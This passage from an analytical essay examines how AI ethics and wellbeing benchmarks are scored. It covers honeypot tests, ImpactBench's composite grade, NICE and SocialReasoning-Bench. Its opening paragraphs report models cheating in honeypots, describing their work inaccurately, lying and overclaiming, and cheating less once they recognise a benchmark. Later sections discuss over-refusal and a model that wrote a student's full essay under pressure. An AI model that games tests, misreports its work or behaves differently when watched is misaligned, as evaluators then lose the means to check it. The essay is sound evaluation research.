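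An experiment on a newer model found a bias in the more worrying direction. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added a line to a honeypot saying that the scenario was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while its predecessor's fell from 57% to 53%. If the restraint score is 100 minus the cheating rate, the added line doubles Fable 5.2's lead from 23 points to 46. The experiment covers one scene and took a couple of days, and peralice calls the results very tentative. They don't contradict Hsu and Arnesen's results, because the added line reveals what the test is for as well as that it is a test.

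On a larger set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated about 10% of the time and Claude Opus 5.5 about 30%. But peralice has the impression that the two models lie and overclaim about equally often. The transcripts in which Fable 5.2 cheated looked like grading errors at first, because the model had described its solutions inaccurately. A judge who relied on those descriptions would have given it an even better score.

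Suspicion of being tested can raise or lower a score, by different amounts in different models, so there is no standard correction for it. It also makes scores from different dates hard to compare. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports a Neo Research finding that Chinese models went from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the level of US models within a few months. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) lists Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro among Neo Research's examples. If a developer's restraint score rose over those months, the model might have become more honest or just better at recognising tests. OpenAI has begun to track the gap between tests and real use, and a buyer would learn more from that gap than from a more precise E score.

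### Refusal and inability

Refusals are the easiest thing to count in a restraint test, but a system that refused everything would then get full marks. Hubbard and colleagues come close to encouraging this when they suggest, as a simple fix, that models could point out a moral ambiguity and give no recommendation. That might help some users think for themselves, but it wouldn't help someone who has to decide by tomorrow whether to move a parent into a care home.

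Counting victims instead of refusals creates a different problem, since a system may do no harm only because it is bad at manipulation. The table below shows four hypothetical systems, each given 100 requests to manipulate someone and 100 harmless requests. The skilled systems succeed in 40% of the manipulations they attempt, and the weak one succeeds in 2%.

| | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused | Difference | People manipulated |
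|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuses everything | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Weak and willing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Skilled and willing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| Skilled and selective | 90 | 5 | 85 | 4 |

Counting only refusals ranks the system that refuses everything first. If we count the people manipulated instead, the weak system ranks above the selective one, even though the weak system agrees to every harmful request. An upgrade that made it as persuasive as the others would raise the number of people it manipulates from 2 to 40 without changing its willingness to manipulate. Subtracting refusals of harmless requests from refusals of harmful ones gives a much better ranking. Only the selective system scores above zero, because it is the only one that treats the two kinds of request differently.

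Even this measure misses a lot, because a system can face an ethical choice without getting a request it should refuse. Nobody in the blackmail scene asks for blackmail, and a sales agent asked to sell a product may have to choose between describing it honestly and hiding a defect. In such cases the tester has to examine what the system does and check that it could have succeeded by dishonest means.

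Chen and colleagues' results show how hard it is to tell restraint from inability in practice. Twenty of their stories are antisocial, and in half of those the main character's goal is to influence other people in a way that costs them something. The English results include these success rates:

| | Prosocial stories | Antisocial stories |
|---|---|---|
| Average person | 59.9% | 50.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 52.3% | 27.6% |
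| GPT-4o | 51.6% | 17.6% |
| Baichuan2-7B | 33.4% | 9.9% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the models are more prosocial than people and prefer positive behaviour even when it makes them fail. But low success in the antisocial stories may partly reflect inability, since Baichuan2-7B succeeded least often in them and is also the weakest of the four models at everything else. The antisocial stories have eight possible paths on average, of which 1.2 succeed, so a model choosing paths at random should succeed about 15% of the time. Baichuan2-7B did worse than that, which suggests that it also leaned towards the kinder lines. However, the instructions told models to pick the line most likely to achieve the character's goal, so a model may have chosen kindness because it wrongly expected kindness to work.

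Comparing models of similar ability is more informative. Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4o did almost equally well in the prosocial stories, but GPT-4o's success rate was 10 percentage points lower in the antisocial ones. That could be a real difference in disposition, but it amounts to only two stories out of 20.

The benchmark's overall score for achieving goals rises when a model succeeds in the antisocial stories. Playing a villain in fiction is not misconduct, but a model that refused to do so would score lower. Claude 3 Opus ranks third of the 28 models in English, with 45.2%. If it had refused to pursue the goal in all 20 antisocial stories and its other results had stayed the same, its score would have dropped to about 41.6%, placing it seventh.

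## ImpactBench's overall grade and benchmarks that report separate scores

Honeypots and refusal counts each test one kind of misconduct. A tester can instead check hundreds of small behaviours, good and bad, and add up the results. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of this kind. The MIT Media Lab and its partners launched it in October 2026 to find out whether AI models support or undermine people's wellbeing. MIT Media Lab's *AI Nutrition Label* presents each model's results to the public on one page, with an overall letter grade at the top.

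Unlike the composite S, ImpactBench's overall grade doesn't reward persuasion in any of its 14 categories, so its designers never had to decide whether persuasion is good or bad. They combined being helpful with avoiding harm, and nearly everyone wants more of both. A single total is therefore easier to justify for ImpactBench than for S.

### From a behaviour to a score

ImpactBench consists of 809 metrics, each a pass-or-fail test of a single behaviour. The metrics come from 26 benchmarks. Experts submitted some of these benchmarks through an open call, and the researchers adapted others from existing tests. Of the metrics, 460 are positive, which means a model passes by showing a desirable behaviour, such as encouraging users to think about their own reasoning. The other 349 are negative, which means a model passes by not showing a harmful behaviour, such as making value judgments on the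 user's behalf.

1. A language model writes three situations for each metric and adapts each to a teenager and an adult, which gives six scenarios.
2. A second model plays the user for up to six turns, secretly trying to make the tested model fail. In one scenario, a learner who can't choose between two courses wants the model to choose, and in the third turn stresses that the enrolment deadline is close.
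3. A third model, the judge, reads the conversation and decides whether the behaviour occurred.

With ten models, this comes to 809 × 6 × 10 = 48,540 conversations.

### How the overall grade is calculated

The paper includes real labels for two models. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna has an overall score of 0.71 and a B-, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 has 0.69 and a C+. Both scores match the share of all its conversations that the model passed:

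Overall = (460 × H + 349 × N) / 809

Here H is the percentage of conversations passed on positive metrics and N the percentage passed on negative ones. Luna's 74.9 and 66.3 give 71.2, and Sonnet 5's 73.0 and 63.6 give 68.9. A plain average of H and N doesn't fit, because it would give Sonnet 5 a score of 68.3, or 0.68. This is the simplest formula that works, though two matches can't rule out a more complicated one.

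MIT Media Lab's *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans*, the project's home page, displays three more labels, which are evidently examples rather than results. They are for "Model 1", "Model 2" and "Model 3", and each model has one grade across all seven harm categories and one grade across all seven benefit categories. One model gets a B+ for a score of 0.70, although Luna's actual score of 0.71 earned only a B-. Another scores 0.83, far higher than any of the ten tested models.

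The real labels are much less even. These are the categories in the paper's comparison:

| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| **Overall impact** | **B- (0.71)** | **C+ (0.69)** |
| Avoids factual hallucination | A- | A- |
| Avoids sexual and intimate behaviour | B | A |
| Avoids sycophancy (flattery and undue agreement) | B- | B |
| Avoids toxicity | B+ | C |
| Avoids harmful bias and discrimination | B- | B |
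| Avoids unsafe advice | B | C+ |
| Avoids financial and legal harm | B- | C |
| Promotes agency | D- | D- |
| Promotes learning and skill development | F | D- |

A teacher who saw only the overall B- would not know that Luna got an F for supporting learning. Here too, higher scores compensated for a low one, and people may use this grade to choose a homework helper.

### Helpfulness and harm

Overall, the ten models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the conversations that tested for one, and avoided the harmful behaviour in 53.1% of the others. Every model scored higher on showing desirable behaviour than on avoiding harmful behaviour, with gaps ranging from 6.3 points for Grok 4.6 to 29.4 for DeepSeek V4 Flash.

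Archiwaranguprok and colleagues warn against concluding that avoiding harm is harder for models than being helpful, because the two kinds of metric test different behaviours. The scoring rule may also contribute to the difference in scores. A model that shows a behaviour at random in 15% of its replies has a 62% chance of showing it at least once in six replies (1 − 0.85⁶). It would therefore pass 62% of the time if the behaviour is desirable, but only 38% of the time if it is harmful. ImpactBench gives its judge extra instructions for conversations in which a model contradicts itself, which may reduce this effect.

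The last two columns of the next table use the formula above. Within each half, the final column weights all benchmarks equally instead of weighting all conversations equally. The two halves are still weighted 460 to 349.

| | Desirable behaviour shown (%) | Harmful behaviour avoided (%) | Overall | Overall with equal weight for each benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 75.1 | 68.4 | 72.2 | 68.5 |
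| GPT-5.6 Luna | 74.9 | 66.3 | 71.2 | 66.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 73.0 | 63.6 | 68.9 | 66.2 |
| Grok 4.6 | 70.5 | 64.3 | 67.8 | 63.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 71.5 | 59.8 | 66.5 | 63.7 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 68.5 | 49.9 | 60.5 | 58.5 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 67.8 | 50.5 | 60.3 | 56.9 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 63.4 | 38.7 | 52.7 | 48.9 |
| GLM-5.2 | 62.7 | 39.5 | 52.7 | 49.3 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 59.2 | 29.8 | 46.5 | 43.8 |

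On ImpactBench, the best and worst models are 38.6 points apart on avoiding harm but only 15.9 points apart on being helpful. Harm avoidance makes up 349 of the 809 metrics (43%), but this wider spread raises its effective weight to about 66%. A composite score can therefore give ethical components substantial weight, although SOTOPIA's scores for social rules and secrets had almost no effective weight.

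Even with this much influence, harm avoidance changes the order of the models very little. The two halves rank the ten models in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.94, and Terra leads on both, so it comes first however the halves are weighted. The order of Grok 4.6 and Claude Opus 5 does depend on the weights. Opus 5 is slightly more helpful and Grok is clearly better at avoiding harm, so Grok ranks higher unless harm avoidance has a weight below about 18%.

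The halves may agree because both partly measure general ability. The four models that anyone can download are all at the bottom of the table. But general ability can't explain why Claude Sonnet 5 beat Claude Opus 5, from Anthropic's more capable line, on both halves.

### How the ranking changes with weights, subject and age

The weights inside each half matter more than the balance between the halves. A harm taxonomy from Stanford supplies 109 of the 349 negative metrics and KORA, a child safety benchmark, supplies 74, so together they make up 52% of the harm score. When Archiwaranguprok and colleagues gave every benchmark the same weight, Luna fell from second to fourth on avoiding harm and Sonnet 5 rose from fourth to second. On the overall score, Luna's lead over Sonnet 5 would shrink from 2.3 points to 0.1, and Opus 5 would overtake Grok. Luna would also lose its B- if the grade boundaries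 stayed the same.

Weighting benchmarks equally is no more neutral than weighting conversations equally. Two of the 25 benchmarks with negative metrics have only one each, and each of those metrics would count as much as all 109 from Stanford combined. Under the present formula, the weights depend on what people submit. If a privacy group contributed 100 new metrics, privacy would count for more in every model's grade, and the grades could change even if the models did not. ImpactBench's designers plan to keep adding metrics, so grades can be compared only within the same version.

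One small benchmark tests whether models intrude on a user's planning. All ten models failed every conversation on its seven negative metrics. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues think this result needs checking before anyone treats it as a real weakness. Dropping the seven metrics would raise Sonnet 5's overall score from 68.9 to 69.5, which rounds to 0.70 and might earn it a B-.

Rankings also differ by subject. GLM-5.2 is second from last on positive metrics overall but first on those for creativity support, with 90.6%. On the positive metrics for financial advice, the models' ranking correlated negatively with their ranking on everything else (a rank correlation of −0.57). Gemma 4 and GLM-5.2 each passed 34 of the 54 financial advice conversations, while Terra, the overall leader, passed 29. That gap is small, but on social relationships the share of conversations in which a model avoided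 harmful behaviour ranged from 17.3% to 83.3%.

An earlier version of the paper by Archiwaranguprok and colleagues lists the user's age among the factors that shifted the rankings. Most differences between the age groups were modest, and models were generally strong and weak on the same benchmarks with both. Models avoided harmful behaviour slightly more often with teenagers, by 2.7 points, but they did 26.7 points worse with teenagers on one metric, offering small steps for the user to try alone. A parent would care about that gap, and an overall grade would not show it. However, each metric has only 30 conversations per age group, so the gap amounts to eight conversations, and some gaps of that size will appear by chance among 809 metrics.

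### How far experts agree with the judge

A panel of 19 outside experts reviewed a sample of the conversations, and the majority agreed with the judge in 83.3% of cases. Two people who each tossed a coin to decide would agree half the time, so Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also report Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

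The judge and the experts agreed 83.3% of the time, with a kappa of 0.667. This implies that they would agree 50% of the time by chance, since (0.833 − 0.5)/(1 − 0.5) = 0.667. They therefore achieved two thirds of the possible agreement beyond chance. That is reasonably good, but only 36 conversations, on four metrics, had more than one reviewer. If the 83.3% comes from those, the judge and the experts agreed on 30 of the 36, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between 68% and 92%.

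The experts often disagreed with one another too. They could answer pass, borderline or fail. Pairs of experts gave the same answer only 44% of the time on whether a model had guided a learner step by step, but at least 70% of the time on the other three metrics. Models got some of their worst grades for supporting learning, so this disagreement is a reason for caution about the F on Luna's label. Some experts also questioned whether feeling close to an AI is always harmful, a question that more accurate judging can't settle.

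ImpactBench's design also has a conflict of interest, because two of the ten models under test help run the benchmark. GPT-5.6 Luna, which came second, is the judge, and Claude Sonnet 5, which came third, plays the users. A judge may prefer answers that resemble its own, and a model may find it easier to deal with a user whose messages it could have written. The results don't prove that either happened. In the main check on the judge's consistency, Luna judged 240 conversations three times and gave the same verdict every time in 82.5% of them. But this check can't detect bias in the judge's verdicts, because a biased judge can still be consistent. Rejudging a few thousand conversations with a model from a developer outside the test would be a better check.

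### What simulated users can show

Simulated users make the comparison fair because every model is tested with the same learner and the same deadline, which would be almost impossible to arrange with real people. They also reveal failures that a single question would miss. In one conversation, a student asked Claude Sonnet 5 for a thesis and outline for a psychology paper. The model first asked for the student's own ideas, but under pressure it wrote the whole essay and called the draft "ready to paste in".

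That conversation is good evidence about Sonnet 5 but none about students. To find out whether such help harms learning, researchers would have to randomly assign real students to different models and later test them without AI, much as the persuasion experiments compared people's opinions with a control group's. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues acknowledge that their metrics are proxies and consider linking them to real outcomes an essential next step. Until someone does this, ImpactBench's overall score has no criterion validity for wellbeing, and "overall impact" is a misleading name for it.

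The failure rates are also a poor guide to ordinary use, because the simulated user is trying to make the model fail. Ten of the project's own experts rated 81% of a sample of conversations as at least somewhat realistic, but they thought 71% of the sample put significant or extreme pressure on the model. Few real users push that hard on the point that a metric tests. Six turns are also too few for dependence on a chatbot to develop. And a simulated person may not react as a real one would, as the sales scene in Cohen and colleagues' experiment showed.

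### A grade that readers can take apart

Despite these problems, ImpactBench addresses the usual complaint about totals better than any other composite discussed so far. A reader can trace Luna's B- through the categories, metrics and scenarios to the full conversations and the judge's reasons, and can dispute the judgment of any conversation. SOTOPIA reports its seven component scores, and UNDP publishes the data behind the HDI, but neither lets a reader trace a model's or country's average back to single cases in this way. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues also published the rankings under different weights, as the OECD handbook recommends.

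The overall grade also has a practical purpose. According to an early project page for ImpactBench, technical scores alone don't help parents, teachers or policymakers make decisions. A parent who wants to know whether a chatbot is safe for a child is unlikely to read 809 results, but could start with a letter grade.

But tracing the grade back to the separate results only helps people who do it, and those who most need a simple grade are the least likely to. Tracing also doesn't justify the weights. According to MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)*, the benchmark "imposes no single weighting" and doesn't name a best model. That is true of the separate results, but an overall grade requires a weighting. This one counts every metric equally, so failing to offer a learner small steps lowers the grade as much as encouraging someone to isolate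 themselves. It is odd that the benchmark's public label starts with a single score, because the paper ends by arguing against judging models by one.

The comparison with food labels doesn't support a single overall grade either. *Reading the Label on AI* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) quotes Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Lab, who says nutrition labels show people "what's inside the food they eat". The label on a cereal box lists sugar, salt and fat separately, so buyers can decide which matters to them.

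### Benchmarks that keep the scores apart

Other benchmarks are designed mainly to produce a profile of separate scores. *NICE* (Qi, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) divides social intelligence into 11 dimensions, including communication, relationship management, and moral and ethical intelligence, and divides those into 34 narrower facets. Each of its 137 questions tests one facet. The model reads about a social situation, mostly set in China, and ranks three responses from best to worst. It gets credit only if the whole order is right, so guessing would score about 17%.

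One question is about how to behave at a first meeting. Everyone, human or AI, found the best response. Another option was an absurdly deep bow, which 71% of the 14 people who took the test ranked last. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 always ranked it second, and GPT-5.5 explained that the bow was a sign of politeness.

Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 had the highest overall scores, 78.8% and 78.6%, and Claude Opus 4.7 had the lowest of the five models, 71.1%. But Opus 4.7 scored highest on communication, with 50.0%, while Gemini and GPT-5.5 scored lowest, with 38.9% and 36.1%. A company that chose a companion chatbot by overall score would have picked one of the two weakest communicators. The overall score also hides a difference in moral and ethical intelligence, on which GPT-5.5 scored 81.3% and Gemini 70.8%.

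These differences are small when counted in questions. Communication has 12 questions, and the gap between Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 is fewer than two of them, as is the gap on ethics. The facet scores are even less reliable because each facet has only about four questions on average. Opus 4.7 got everything right on the facet for long conversations and Qwen3.6-Plus got everything wrong, but that result may rest on only two or three questions. Splitting a score into 34 parts requires many more questions to keep each part as precise as the total was.

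Qi and colleagues also report totals. One is a plain percentage, and the other uses weights from seven experts who compared the framework's parts in pairs and judged which was more important. The experts gave understanding other people 22% and communication 16%. The eight dimensions outside social norms total 89%, which leaves 11% for moral and ethical intelligence, social responsibility and knowledge of cultural rules together. Influencing people without coercion is one part of relationship management, which gets 5%. So a model could do badly on every question about ethics and lose only a few points. Like SOCIALEVAL's questions, the ethics questions test only whether a model recognises ethical behaviour.

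### Outcome and care

Microsoft's *SocialReasoning-Bench* gives an AI agent separate scores for how well it did and how carefully it worked. The agent arranges a meeting or buys a product for a user, dealing with another agent that has opposing goals. The first score, outcome optimality, is the share of the available value that the agent won for its user. If a buyer would pay up to $100 and the seller would accept as little as $60, a price of $70 scores (100 − 70)/(100 − 60) = 0.75 and a price of $100 scores zero. The second score, due diligence, is the share of the agent's decisions that match those of a simple program that gathers information first, opens with an offer that favours the user, and concedes only when better options have run out.

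In the buying task, all four models scored close to zero on outcome because they nearly always closed a deal, but at prices that gave the seller almost all the benefit. GPT-4.1 was careless in 95% of its tasks, while GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash bargained carefully in roughly 90% of theirs and still got poor prices. A developer would therefore need to make GPT-4.1 more diligent and teach the other three to bargain better, a difference that the outcome scores alone don't show.

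Averaging the outcome and diligence scores would hide the difference between a lucky agent and a careful but ineffective one. An agent that scores 0.9 for outcome and 0.2 for diligence has the same average, 0.55, as one that scores 0.2 for outcome and 0.9 for diligence.

The recommended steps measured by the diligence score may not be what good bargaining requires, at least against this seller, since three models followed them when buying and still did about as badly as a model that ignored them. Microsoft also points out that pushing too hard for the user can damage a valuable relationship, which neither score measures. Nor is either score designed to measure honesty towards the other side. An agent could raise its outcome score by lying to the seller about a rival offer, so a test of restraint would need a third score.

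AA-PersonalityBench, from October 2026, scores persuasiveness and flattery separately. This distinction matters more for S, because if a total subtracted flattery from persuasiveness, a very persuasive flatterer could tie with a blunt model that persuades nobody.

### The cost of separate scores

Separate scores are easy to use for someone who knows what they need. A teacher can see an F and a D- for learning on the ImpactBench label and decide against both models. Someone who wants a general assistant for a family has a much harder choice, since comparing ten models with 14 grades each means comparing 140 grades. Most people will simplify the job, perhaps by looking only at the first few lines or by choosing a brand they know.

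Leaving out a total doesn't prevent rankings either. Researchers who used SOTOPIA soon reduced its seven scores to a goal score and an average, and a journalist can do the same with a table of grades. The resulting ranking can be arbitrary, as the nine category grades for Luna and Sonnet 5 show. Sonnet 5 has the better grade in four categories and Luna in three, so a journalist who counted wins would put Sonnet 5 first. One who converted the letters to numbers, as American schools do (4 for an A, 3.7 for an A-), would get an average of 2.42 for Luna and 2.38 for Sonnet 5 and put Luna first. An official total at least has a consistent method that critics can examine, but its mistakes do more damage because it carries more authority than a journalist's calculation.

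A regulator could set a minimum for each score instead of adding the scores up, but the more tests there are, the more likely a good model is to fail one by accident. If a model has a 95% chance of passing each of 14 independent tests, it has only a 49% chance of passing all of them (0.95¹⁴). To reduce these accidental failures, the regulator would have to run longer tests or set minimums for only a few qualities. Choosing those few is also a value judgment, and MIT Media Lab expects that experts will not fully agree even on which behaviours to measure.
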